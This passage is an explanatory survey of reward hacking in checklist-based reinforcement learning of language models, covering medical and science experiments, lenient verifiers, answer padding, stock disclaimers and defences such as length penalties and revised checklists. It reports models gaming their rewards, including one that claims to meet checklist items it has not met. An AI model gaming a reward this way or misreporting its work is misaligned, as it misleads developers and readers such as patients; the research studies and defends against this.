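Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023) optimised a related quantity in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*. Their program searched for translations that are probable given the real source but improbable given an unrelated one. For one of the two models they tested, this cut the share of very bad translations from 7.3% to 2.4%, but quality fell slightly for widely used languages. They didn't measure omissions.

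In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarise job seekers' LinkedIn profiles and activity. The model received more reward when another model could predict from the summary which jobs a person would apply for. Without a length limit, the summaries grew so quickly that the researchers stopped training early.

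The closest test is in *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to keep a running summary of a scientific paper. One reward compares the summary's log-probability given its source with that given a blank placeholder, which amounts to deleting the whole source instead of one fact. A second reward is higher when the summary makes the answers to later questions more predictable. The full method also rewards correct answers to those questions.

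| Training reward | Supported claims per summary | Judged more useful than the untrained model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| The two probability rewards only | 63.4 | 47.0% |
| Full method | 54.0 | 72.9% |

With the probability rewards alone, the model included more facts but chose them less well. The source supported 98% of the claims in those summaries, so inaccuracy doesn't explain the poorer selection.

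## Training a model on a checklist: an experiment in medicine and science

Developers use checklists more often than probabilities as a training reward. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but medical advice has no single correct wording to compare an answer with. A language model, called a verifier, therefore checks each answer against a checklist for that question, and the reward is the share of checks the answer passes.

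The best-known medical checklist is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on its 5,000 conversations. Each conversation has its own checks, about 48,000 across the benchmark. Some checks add points for useful content, such as advice to see a professional for a proper evaluation, and others deduct points for faults, such as listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. An answer's score is its net points divided by the maximum possible.

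OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports HealthBench scores adjusted for length, because longer answers have more chances to pass the checks that add points.

### The experiment

In May 2026, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, published *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study of how checklist training can go wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, 19,806 science questions. The checklists came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. The medical checklists had about 26 checks per question.

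If check k has weight w_k, and g_k is 1 when the verifier decides that the check holds for an answer and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A negative weight marks a fault, so an answer earns credit for avoiding it. In these datasets every weight was positive, so the formula reduces to the weighted recall from the first section. The few checks for faults were worded positively, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements".

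For each question, the model wrote 16 answers without seeing the checklist. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the training with two verifiers, a weak one (GPT-4o mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers but had no influence on training. On the untrained model's answers, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of checks. The weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Its mistakes in science were mostly lenient: on 19.8% of checks it passed an answer that the panel failed, and on 4.4% it failed an answer that the panel passed.

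The panel is an imperfect standard. On about 3,200 checks per subject that human experts had labelled, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on F1 averaged over passes and failures. The strong verifier scored 80, about the same as the panel's members, and the weak one scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

### Credit for checks that an answer fails

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the checks on 300 test questions that the verifier had started to pass since the previous measurement. They then calculated the share of these new passes, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

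| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, about two thirds of the new passes were undeserved by the panel's standard. Once a model stops improving, few of its new passes can be deserved, so this share can rise even if the number of mistakes doesn't.

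Under the weak verifier in medicine, the model did stop improving. The panel's version of the reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the verifier's own reward kept climbing. Results were similar on HealthBench, which has checklists written by doctors and used another judge here. The score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of the gain but finishing well above where it began. With the strong verifier, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same rise in wrong credit of about 25 percentage points.

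*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, found the same split with newer Qwen3 models. GPT-4o mini was the verifier during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the stronger judge. On the hardest HealthBench questions, the 8B model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o mini climbed to 72%. On research questions, the score from Claude fell more than 21 points from its peak. Leaving out a random part of each checklist at every training step reduced the decline but didn't stop it.

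Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of 53,447 wrong credits and sorted the explanations into three types. The table illustrates these types with invented answers and a real check from the medical data. The check is whether the answer states that plasma increases more than red cells in pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood.

| Type of error | Share | An answer that wrongly passes |
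|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Plasma increases more than red cells." (no mention of dilution) |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy." (the verifier fills in the reason) |
| Accepting a related claim or topic | 29.4% | "Blood volume rises during pregnancy." |

The verifiers accepted partial answers even though their instructions said to pass a check only if every part was met. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Better verifiers therefore seem to make fewer of these mistakes rather than different ones. In all three types, the verifier passes an answer that leaves out something the check requires, so the same mistakes would also inflate a recall score on an ordinary benchmark.

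### A warning sign that needs no judge

Running three frontier models over every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign of trouble in the trained model's own probabilities. They put the checklist in the model's instructions and had it write answers. They then calculated the average log-probability of each answer's tokens twice, without the checklist in the instructions and with it:

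$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

Δ is normally negative, because the answers are more probable when the model can read the checklist. As Δ approaches zero, the model's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes with the checklist. Within each run, the correlation between Δ and the panel's reward was 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could use Δ to decide when to stop training.

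In the same test, before any training, the panel gave the model's medical answers a reward of 0.75 when the checklist was in its instructions and 0.25 when it wasn't. Training with the weak verifier never raised the reward above 0.38 for answers written without the checklist. The model could therefore write most of the content it had omitted once it was told what to include. But many checks state the required fact outright, so the checklist may also have supplied knowledge the model lacked.

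Δ measures how well a model has learned the checklist, so it can't show whether the checklist is good. With the strong verifier, Δ kept improving until the end of training, but the resulting model had serious problems.

### When the checklist is incomplete

To look for faults in the checklists themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the original model and the medical model trained with the strong verifier. When the panel judged each pair with the checklist, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but when it judged them again without the checklist, it preferred the original on 78.4%.

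The judges without a checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training made the answers more complete, even according to judges who hadn't seen the checklist. But the answers got worse in every other respect, and the judges thought the gain in completeness didn't make up for it.

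The instructions to these judges made that verdict more likely. The judges were to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score an answer that listed many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is defensible for medical advice, but the answers it penalizes are almost exactly the kind the trained model wrote. A judge with neutral instructions might have preferred the original model less often.

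The scale for factual correctness also counts errors instead of measuring their rate. An answer with one or two errors gets a 5, and one with five or more gets a 1. A model that makes three times as many claims at the same error rate will therefore score lower. This seems to be much of what happened. Across training, answers that passed more of the content checks contained more claims and more incorrect claims, but the share that were incorrect hardly changed. Even so, a patient who reads five false statements is worse off than one who reads two.

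All three judges preferred the original model, on between 68% and 73% of questions each. Judged by GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality fell in all four training runs:

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | −2.26 | −1.65 |
| Strong | −0.95 | −0.31 |

A better verifier more than halved the damage. In science it removed nearly all of the damage, although the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons there.

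### Rewards for including and for avoiding

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the checklists reward a model for adding things but hardly penalise it for adding the wrong things. They had a language model classify 12,956 medical checks by what each one tests. Checks that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while checks about avoiding something, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6%. The rest fit neither group.

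| What the check asks for | Share of weight | Passed before training | Passed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style or formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoiding a stated fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Freedom from errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

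The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without any knowledge of the subject. They had 8% of the weight but accounted for about a fifth of the total improvement. The gain per check was much smaller for specific statements, which require that knowledge.

Checklists lean this way because a person can list the facts that a good answer contains but not all the ways an answer might be misleading, bloated or wrong.

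Here is an invented checklist with a similar balance. A patient with a penicillin allergy asks whether amoxicillin is safe.

| Check | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that amoxicillin is a penicillin and must be avoided | 5 | Pass | Pass |
| Names a possible alternative | 2 | Fail | Pass |
| Lists the symptoms of an allergic reaction | 2 | Fail | Pass |
| Advises talking to a doctor | 2 | Pass | Pass |
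| Contains no incorrect statements | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| **Reward** | | **8/12 = 0.67** | **11/12 = 0.92** |

The long answer scores higher despite its false statement. It would still score 0.92 with twenty false statements, because the last check can fail only once. After the first error, a model can add more false statements without lowering the score, and any new sentence might satisfy another check.

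During the medical training run with the strong verifier, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training and found a correlation of 0.53 between answer length and passing more of the checks for what an answer should include. For checks on what an answer should avoid, the correlation was practically zero.

This evidence is correlational. It is what one would expect if the imbalance caused the padding, but nobody changed the balance of a checklist to see whether the answers changed too. Each setting also had only one training run, so the differences between runs could be partly due to chance, and language models gave all the ratings of overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest reweighting the checks as a next step. The caption-training experiment with DeCapBench gives some separate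 support, since a reward for detail improved captions only when combined with a reward for correctness.

The results on HealthBench questions are weaker evidence for the proposed cause than they may look. HealthBench's checklists are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on inclusion and 22.5% on avoidance, and the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on its questions. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the smaller effects as consistent with the better balance. But HealthBench's balance can't have affected the answers or the rating, because the answers came from the same model, trained on the same RubricHub checklists, and the judges who gave the overall rating didn't see a checklist. The effects were more likely smaller because the answers to these questions grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

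Even that growth in length matters for the HealthBench score, which rose from 21.2% to 30.8%. OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. That deduction would lower the scores to about 20.8% before training and 22.2% after, removing most of the gain. These adjusted scores are only rough estimates, because OpenAI worked out the deduction from its own models and an updated version of the benchmark.

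### Is adding up the checks part of the problem?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a follow-up from September, suggests another cause. When a program adds up separate checks, an answer that fails the most important one can make up the points by passing several easy ones. If no check covers where the advice should appear, an answer can also put an instruction to call an ambulance after pages of general tips without losing points.

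The study trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical checklists and measured its ordinary HealthBench score and what the study calls appropriateness. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench checks on which doctors had agreed, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The table gives averages over three training runs for each method.

| Training reward | HealthBench score | Appropriateness |
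|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Checks scored separately and added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same checks in groups, with credit only if a whole group passes | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall grade from a verifier that reads the checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Ordinary checklist training raised the HealthBench score but cut appropriateness by more than half. In response to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' checks.

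Unlike the Scale AI experiment, this one changed one thing at a time. Changing how the checks were combined, while keeping every check word for word, recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers recovered almost none. Adding up separate checks is therefore one cause of the loss, and length alone explains it poorly. But most of the loss remained under every method, so missing checks and verifier mistakes may also be causes.

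A test on the untrained model's answers shows the incentive. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The follow-up also shows how much can depend on the judge. Two judges without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, compared the trained and untrained models:

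| Subject | Untrained model preferred by DeepSeek | Untrained model preferred by GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The judges agree that checklist training made medical answers worse but improved creative and other writing. They disagree almost completely about science, so a study with only one judge would have reached a confident conclusion that depended on which judge it used. The finding that checklist training harms answers is well supported for medicine, where several judges and two research teams agree, but it doesn't extend to every subject.

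### Studies in which checklist training helped

Earlier studies reported clear improvements. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions, using checklists that a model wrote from reference answers. The trained model's HealthBench score was up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than after training on a plain grade from 1 to 10. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 23.9% after training on a plain grade, 31.7% after training on grades against the reference answer, and 35.9% after training on generated checklists. Checklists written by doctors did no better, at 34.8%. Three of the researchers later worked on the Scale AI experiment.

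These results don't contradict the later ones, because HealthBench is also a checklist. In the main comparison, GPT-4o mini was both the verifier during training and the judge afterwards, so any of its mistakes that the model had learned to exploit could also have raised the model's final score. Gunjal and colleagues didn't report a comparison by judges without a checklist, and the Scale AI model would also have looked successful by the measures they used.

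Their science results are more convincing because the trained models also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions where padding doesn't help. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found gains on it too, from 41.1% to 44.7% for the 4B model and from 42.9% to 49.8% for the 8B model. These gains suggest that training on science checklists teaches models more than how to pass the checks. On medical exam questions, however, the 4B model's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.6% and the 8B model's stayed the same.

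Gunjal and colleagues also tried leaving out the "pitfall" checks, which concern mistakes to avoid. The HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without them. Checklists may still need more checks on avoidance. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the generated pitfalls were too vague or irrelevant to matter, since writing good ones requires predicting what a model will get wrong. HealthBench may also be poorly suited to detecting the benefit, because most of its scoring weight rewards what an answer includes.

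The most convincing success comes from Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on checklists for everyday requests and tested it on five benchmarks of following instructions and general helpfulness. It improved on all five, which none of the other training methods they tried did. Two of the benchmarks have versions that correct for length or style:

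| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 |
| Arena-Hard, corrected for style | 42.8 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 36.2 | 37.1 |

The gain on Arena-Hard was larger after the correction, so padding is unlikely to explain it. On AlpacaEval, the correction removed about two thirds of the gain.

Their method differs from the Scale AI experiment in several ways that could matter. They added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100, that the answer address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, because early versions of the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Their checklists therefore had a strong check against avoiding the request, which RubricHub's mostly lacked.

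The training also gave the model less opportunity to exploit the judge. The original model wrote two answers to each request, a judge scored both, and training taught the model to prefer the better one. The model's answers were not scored again as its behaviour changed, so training couldn't reward a new trick and reinforce it over hundreds of steps. For some checks, such as whether a text contains a given word, a small program gave a verdict alongside the judge's. The tasks also differed, since a request like "Translate this into Spanish" states most of what a good answer needs, unlike a question about a fever. No study has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which made the difference.

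Developers can train a model on a shared set of general principles instead of writing a separate checklist for every question. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reduced a set of HealthBench's checks to 29 such principles, including staying faithful to the patient's data. A verifier scored each answer on the principles relevant to the question, adding a point for each good quality and subtracting one for each fault. The resulting model did about as well on doctors' checklists as models trained on checks for individual questions. The model's instructions during training also included the relevant principles, which may have contributed to this result.

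The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the South Korean company NAVER, describes a medical model trained partly on checklists with negative weights for errors. The model's score on the hardest HealthBench questions rose from 22.95 to 41.87, the highest of the models compared without extended reasoning. The score is not adjusted for length, so longer answers could account for part of the gain.

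## Padding and listing: how coverage scores are inflated and what limits it

Adding text to an answer can never lower its recall as long as the answer key stays the same and the matching is correct, so a writer who cares only about recall has no reason to stop. An answer that contains seven of the ten items on the key still contains them after someone adds another page, and the new page may include an eighth.

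Judges do make mistakes, and extra text gives them more chances to make one in the answer's favour. Suppose a judge mistakes an added statement for a particular missing item 1% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of false credit for that item after n added statements is

$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

which is 26% for 30 statements and 63% for 100. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, and a judge may also overlook an item buried in a long text, so the true effect could be smaller or even negative.

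### Thirty guesses against ten

Suppose a question asks for the possible causes of a set of symptoms, and the answer key has ten. Answer A lists 30 candidates, including all ten on the key. Answer B lists ten, and seven are on the key.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F (β = 2) | F (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 30 candidates, 10 correct | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| B: 10 candidates, 7 correct | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

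B has the higher F1, but A has the higher Fβ once β exceeds about 1.9. A could list up to 18 candidates and still outscore B at β = 1, and up to 52 at β = 3.

Either answer could be better, depending on the reader. A doctor should prefer A if a quick question can rule out most causes and missing one would be dangerous. A worried patient reading at home is probably better off with B. β should reflect how much a missed item harms the reader compared with a wrong one.

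Models learn this kind of listing in training. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions a person shows in a video. The model's reward ignored synonyms, so extra words were not penalized and each one might match the answer key. The model learned to write long lists of emotion words.

### Different kinds of padding

True but trivial statements raise scores that count facts, such as recall at K or DCScore. When an answer is scored against a fixed answer key, these statements don't raise the score unless the judge makes a mistake, but they usually don't lower it either. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the checklist item is limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about the solubility of calcium carbonate gets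 the same full score as one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

Listing every plausible alternative raises a coverage score even with a perfect judge, because some of the alternatives are in the answer key. Precision penalizes this only if the wrong candidates count as errors. If the answer introduces the list with "possible causes include", a fact-checker may accept every item.

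Stock disclaimers are easy to write, and a precision check won't remove them because they are true and relevant to almost any medical question. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists them among the ways a model can gain reward without a matching gain in quality.

Vague wording can pass several checks at once. A peer reviewer who writes that "the experiments are not convincing" might get credit for noticing a missing baseline, a small sample and an unfair comparison. Limits on length hardly affect this kind of padding because it needs very little text.

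A model can also claim to have done what the checklist asks without doing it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a model trained on checklists increasingly claimed to meet them even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could still give it high scores. After 600 training steps, a search for phrases that make this claim flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers. Some of those answers may have deserved their marks. But for 41% of the prompts, the score no longer separated good answers from bad ones, because all eight of the model's answers got full marks.

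### AI peer reviewers

A recall score can make it hard to tell whether a model is thorough or just lists a lot. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five language models review 1,000 papers from two machine-learning conferences. For the 2025 papers, they split the human and AI reviews into separate points and measured what share of the weaknesses in the human reviews also appeared in each model's reviews.

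| Reviewer | Weaknesses per review | Recall of human-noted weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.22 | 0.93 |
| Qwen | 6.93 | 0.84 |
| Gemma | 7.06 | 0.77 |
| OpenReviewer | 6.25 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek | 4.33 | 0.70 |
| Human | 5.58 | – |

Ranking the models by how many weaknesses they list gives almost the same order as ranking them by recall. GPT-5 lists nearly twice as many weaknesses as a human reviewer, in reviews 2.7 times as long. If each human point can match only one of GPT-5's, about half of GPT-5's points have no match in an average human review.

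Those unmatched points could be filler or real flaws that the human reviewers missed. Human reviewers agree only weakly even on a paper's overall rating, so a point that one reviewer didn't make isn't necessarily wrong. Żurawicki and colleagues report no precision, and they note that making more points doesn't show that a model attends to what experts consider important. Limiting each review to its five most serious weaknesses would make the comparison fairer.

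DeepSeek covered 70% of the weaknesses that people noted while listing fewer weaknesses than they did, so long lists can't fully explain the coverage scores. However, coverage was judged by a small Gemma model, and if it was too lenient, every score in the table is inflated.

### Padding a fixed answer

The most direct way to test whether padding raises a score is to pad an existing answer and score it again. *RubricAtlas* (2026) did this with 30 reports by AI research tools, adding 40% more text and having two judges rescore them.

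| Added text | Change, judge A | Change, judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant material | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |
| Duplicated paragraphs | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

The changes are in points, measured against the same judge's second scoring of the unchanged report, and the ranges show the uncertainty. None of the changes is distinguishable from zero, but a sample of 30 reports can rule out only effects above about 3 points. Deleting the text that answered one question had a much larger effect, lowering the score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other.

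*Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a score that doesn't use a checklist. Irrelevant and repeated text barely changed the score, while new, relevant text raised it substantially.

Relevant padding seems to inflate scores more effectively than crude padding. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 prompts in each of four subjects, adding correct, relevant material that no check required. The reward rose by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. A perfect verifier would have given no credit for material that met no check, so either the verifier gave false credit or some of the additions met a check by accident. The same additions lowered a separate score for avoiding redundancy by 25 to 38 points.

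A benchmark that passes a test with irrelevant text may still have scores that are easy to inflate, because a model in training can score higher by elaborating on the subject than by inserting paragraphs about another one.

### Comparing the defences

The main defences differ in cost and in the kinds of padding they miss:

| Defence | Extra cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Length cap | None | Padding up to the limit |
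| Length penalty or adjustment | Very little | Padding that earns more than it costs |
| Precision alongside recall | A check of every statement | True but useless statements, unless the check covers relevance |
| Checks for faults | One general check, or several per question | Faults that nobody anticipated |
| Checklists revised during training | Model calls throughout training | Faults that the revising model doesn't notice |

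A length cap makes comparisons fairer, as in the summary contests, but it doesn't improve how a model uses the space. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that shorter answers did little to undo the harm of checklist training. It also compared two models with the same budget of 2,048 tokens. The one trained on grouped checks beat the one trained on separate checks in 83% of decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science.

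Like TREC's character allowance, length adjustments permit longer answers but deduct points for them. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* sets its neutral point at the median length of ten models' ordinary answers, which is 1,151 characters for its standardised cases. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. The neutral point depends on the models tested, so if they all pad their answers, it rises and a typical amount of padding goes unpenalised.

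A statistical adjustment estimates what each system would have scored at a common length. For *NoeVera* (2026), an AI research system, this changed scores by less than 0.01 and left every ranking the same. On some checklists, length has little effect on scores even without an adjustment. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a benchmark for image captions, found correlations between length and score of −0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.17 for Kimi K2.6. But neither model had trained on the checklist, so these results don't show how reliable the score would be for a model that had.

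On other benchmarks, length explains nearly all of the apparent gain. Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on human-written checklists, with and without additions. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, and its length-controlled version estimates that rate for answers of equal length.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
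|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written checklists | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| The same, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| The same, revised by comparison with the previous model | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |
| The same, revised by comparison with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |

Training on human-written checklists raised the plain win rate by 16.4 points, but the length-controlled rate fell slightly. Length control can also remove real improvements if longer answers contain more of what people want. Even so, a developer who saw only the plain win rate would have badly overestimated the gain.

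Precision is the most direct defence against wrong guesses, as the caption-training experiment with DeCapBench showed. To catch true trivia, however, precision has to measure relevance. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports recall of nuggets together with two cheap measures of relevance:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{nuggets covered}}{\text{sentences}}, \qquad \text{relevant share} = \frac{\text{sentences with a nugget}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

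If answers A and B above give each candidate its own sentence, A scores 0.33 on both density and relevant share, and B scores 0.70 on both. If A instead puts all 30 candidates into one sentence, its density rises to 10 and its relevant share to 1.00. Counting statements instead of sentences would prevent this but would take more work. Density also favours short texts in general, as it did in CapProbe.

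Checks for faults work when someone has anticipated the fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that adding a needless high-risk medical test to an answer raised the ordinary reward by only 0.3 points. The paper's method groups the checks and gives each group a failure clause, which cancels the credit for the whole group if the answer has a named fault. With these clauses, the needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points. The clauses had a smaller effect in training, where appropriateness averaged 36.8 with them and 34.5 without, a difference that could be noise. The trained model still wrote 9,800 characters on average, up from 3,000 before training, because satisfying another group of checks raised the reward.

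### Checklists revised during training

Nobody can predict every trick, so some developers update the checklist as the model changes. Rezaei and colleagues do this at every training step. The current model and an earlier version answer the same question, and another model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of their answers. It lists meaningful differences that the checklist doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted checks. About eight remain after duplicates are removed. One of the new checks is whether the answer avoids "over-specification and over-enumeration".

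Revision raised the plain AlpacaEval scores much more than adding the fixed requirements, which are the same for every question. With length control, its lead shrank to 0.1 or 1.2 points, depending on which earlier model was used for comparison. Revision also gave the best result on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice test, scoring 38.1% compared with 36.6% for the fixed requirements. Padding can't raise that score, so some of the benefit is probably real, but a few fixed requirements may be the more practical choice for many developers.

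*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a related method to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports. The initial checklist comes from a web search on the question. During training, GPT-4.1 reads several of the model's reports and adds checks for good content and for bad habits. For example, a negative check can penalise copying retrieved text word for word, which the model could do to make its citations look accurate. The program drops any added check that gives every report the same result and keeps those that best separate the reports. This should also limit stock disclaimers, since an added check that rewards one is dropped once every report includes it.

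Without the revisions, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. That comparison removed the positive and negative additions together, so it doesn't show how much the checks for bad habits contributed. The three benchmarks in the comparison also use checklists, so some of the same padding may raise their scores too.

The final training run took 27,000 GPU hours, though most of that would presumably have been needed even without revisions. A cheaper judge may be enough. When Shao and colleagues replaced the GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the small model they had started from, training still added 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models.

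Developers can also optimize less strongly for the checklist score. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a penalty for moving too far from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model learning. Training the model to imitate example answers from the same checklist collection raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3, whereas checklist training lowered it. Imitation also gave a higher HealthBench score than checklist training, 35.1 compared with 31.9, but accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%.

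### When penalties cause omissions

A penalty on length can teach a model to leave out things the reader needs. Suppose a statement takes n characters, each character costs c points, and the statement earns w points if the checklist asks for it. If the model estimates the probability of that as p, including the statement pays only when

$$p\,w > c\,n$$

Suppose a warning about a drug interaction takes 200 characters and has a 40% chance of being on the checklist, where it would earn 4 points. The expected gain is 1.6 points. A length penalty of one point per 100 characters subtracts 2 points, so the model scores higher on average by leaving the warning out. If the warning were worth 24 points because the interaction can be fatal, the expected gain would be 9.6 points and the model would score higher on average by including it. Length penalties are therefore safer when checklist items are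 weighted by importance than when they are weighted equally.

Length adjustments that reward short answers carry the same risk. In the clinical benchmark, a short answer can score above 1. Answers with a safety-critical error still score zero, but this guards against dangerous omissions only if the benchmark counts them as such errors.

Penalties for errors have a similar effect, because a model can avoid mistakes by saying less. GAMUT's deduction for contradictions makes it better for a model to say nothing when it is unsure. When one training method rewarded correctness without limiting length, the trained model wrote shorter captions than the original. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, guards against a more extreme case, in which a model might leave out all its reasoning so that nothing in it can break a safety rule. It deducts 0.6 points for an empty reasoning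 section, though the paper presents this as a precaution, not a measured result.

An evaluator has to score content and concision separately to detect such omissions. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) does this for answers written under constraints. Under its scoring guide, "a short response that says little is empty, not concise." If a constraint lowers coverage but leaves the concision score about the same, the answers have lost information as well as words.

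### When the longer answer is better

A correlation between length and score doesn't prove padding. Jhen-Ke Lin found correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 between answer length and marks on individual exam questions, but found no advantage for length itself when comparing the models that wrote the answers. Sharma and colleagues similarly think longer research reports score higher mainly because they meet more of the checks.

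Training with the grouped checks from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reduced the damage in medicine, but it did slightly worse than ordinary checklist training on ResearchQA, a benchmark of questions about research literature. It scored 61.1 against 62.9 with the smaller model and 64.9 against 65.8 with the larger one. The grouped checks were less suited to this task because it calls for breadth, and readers of a literature review want the additional material.
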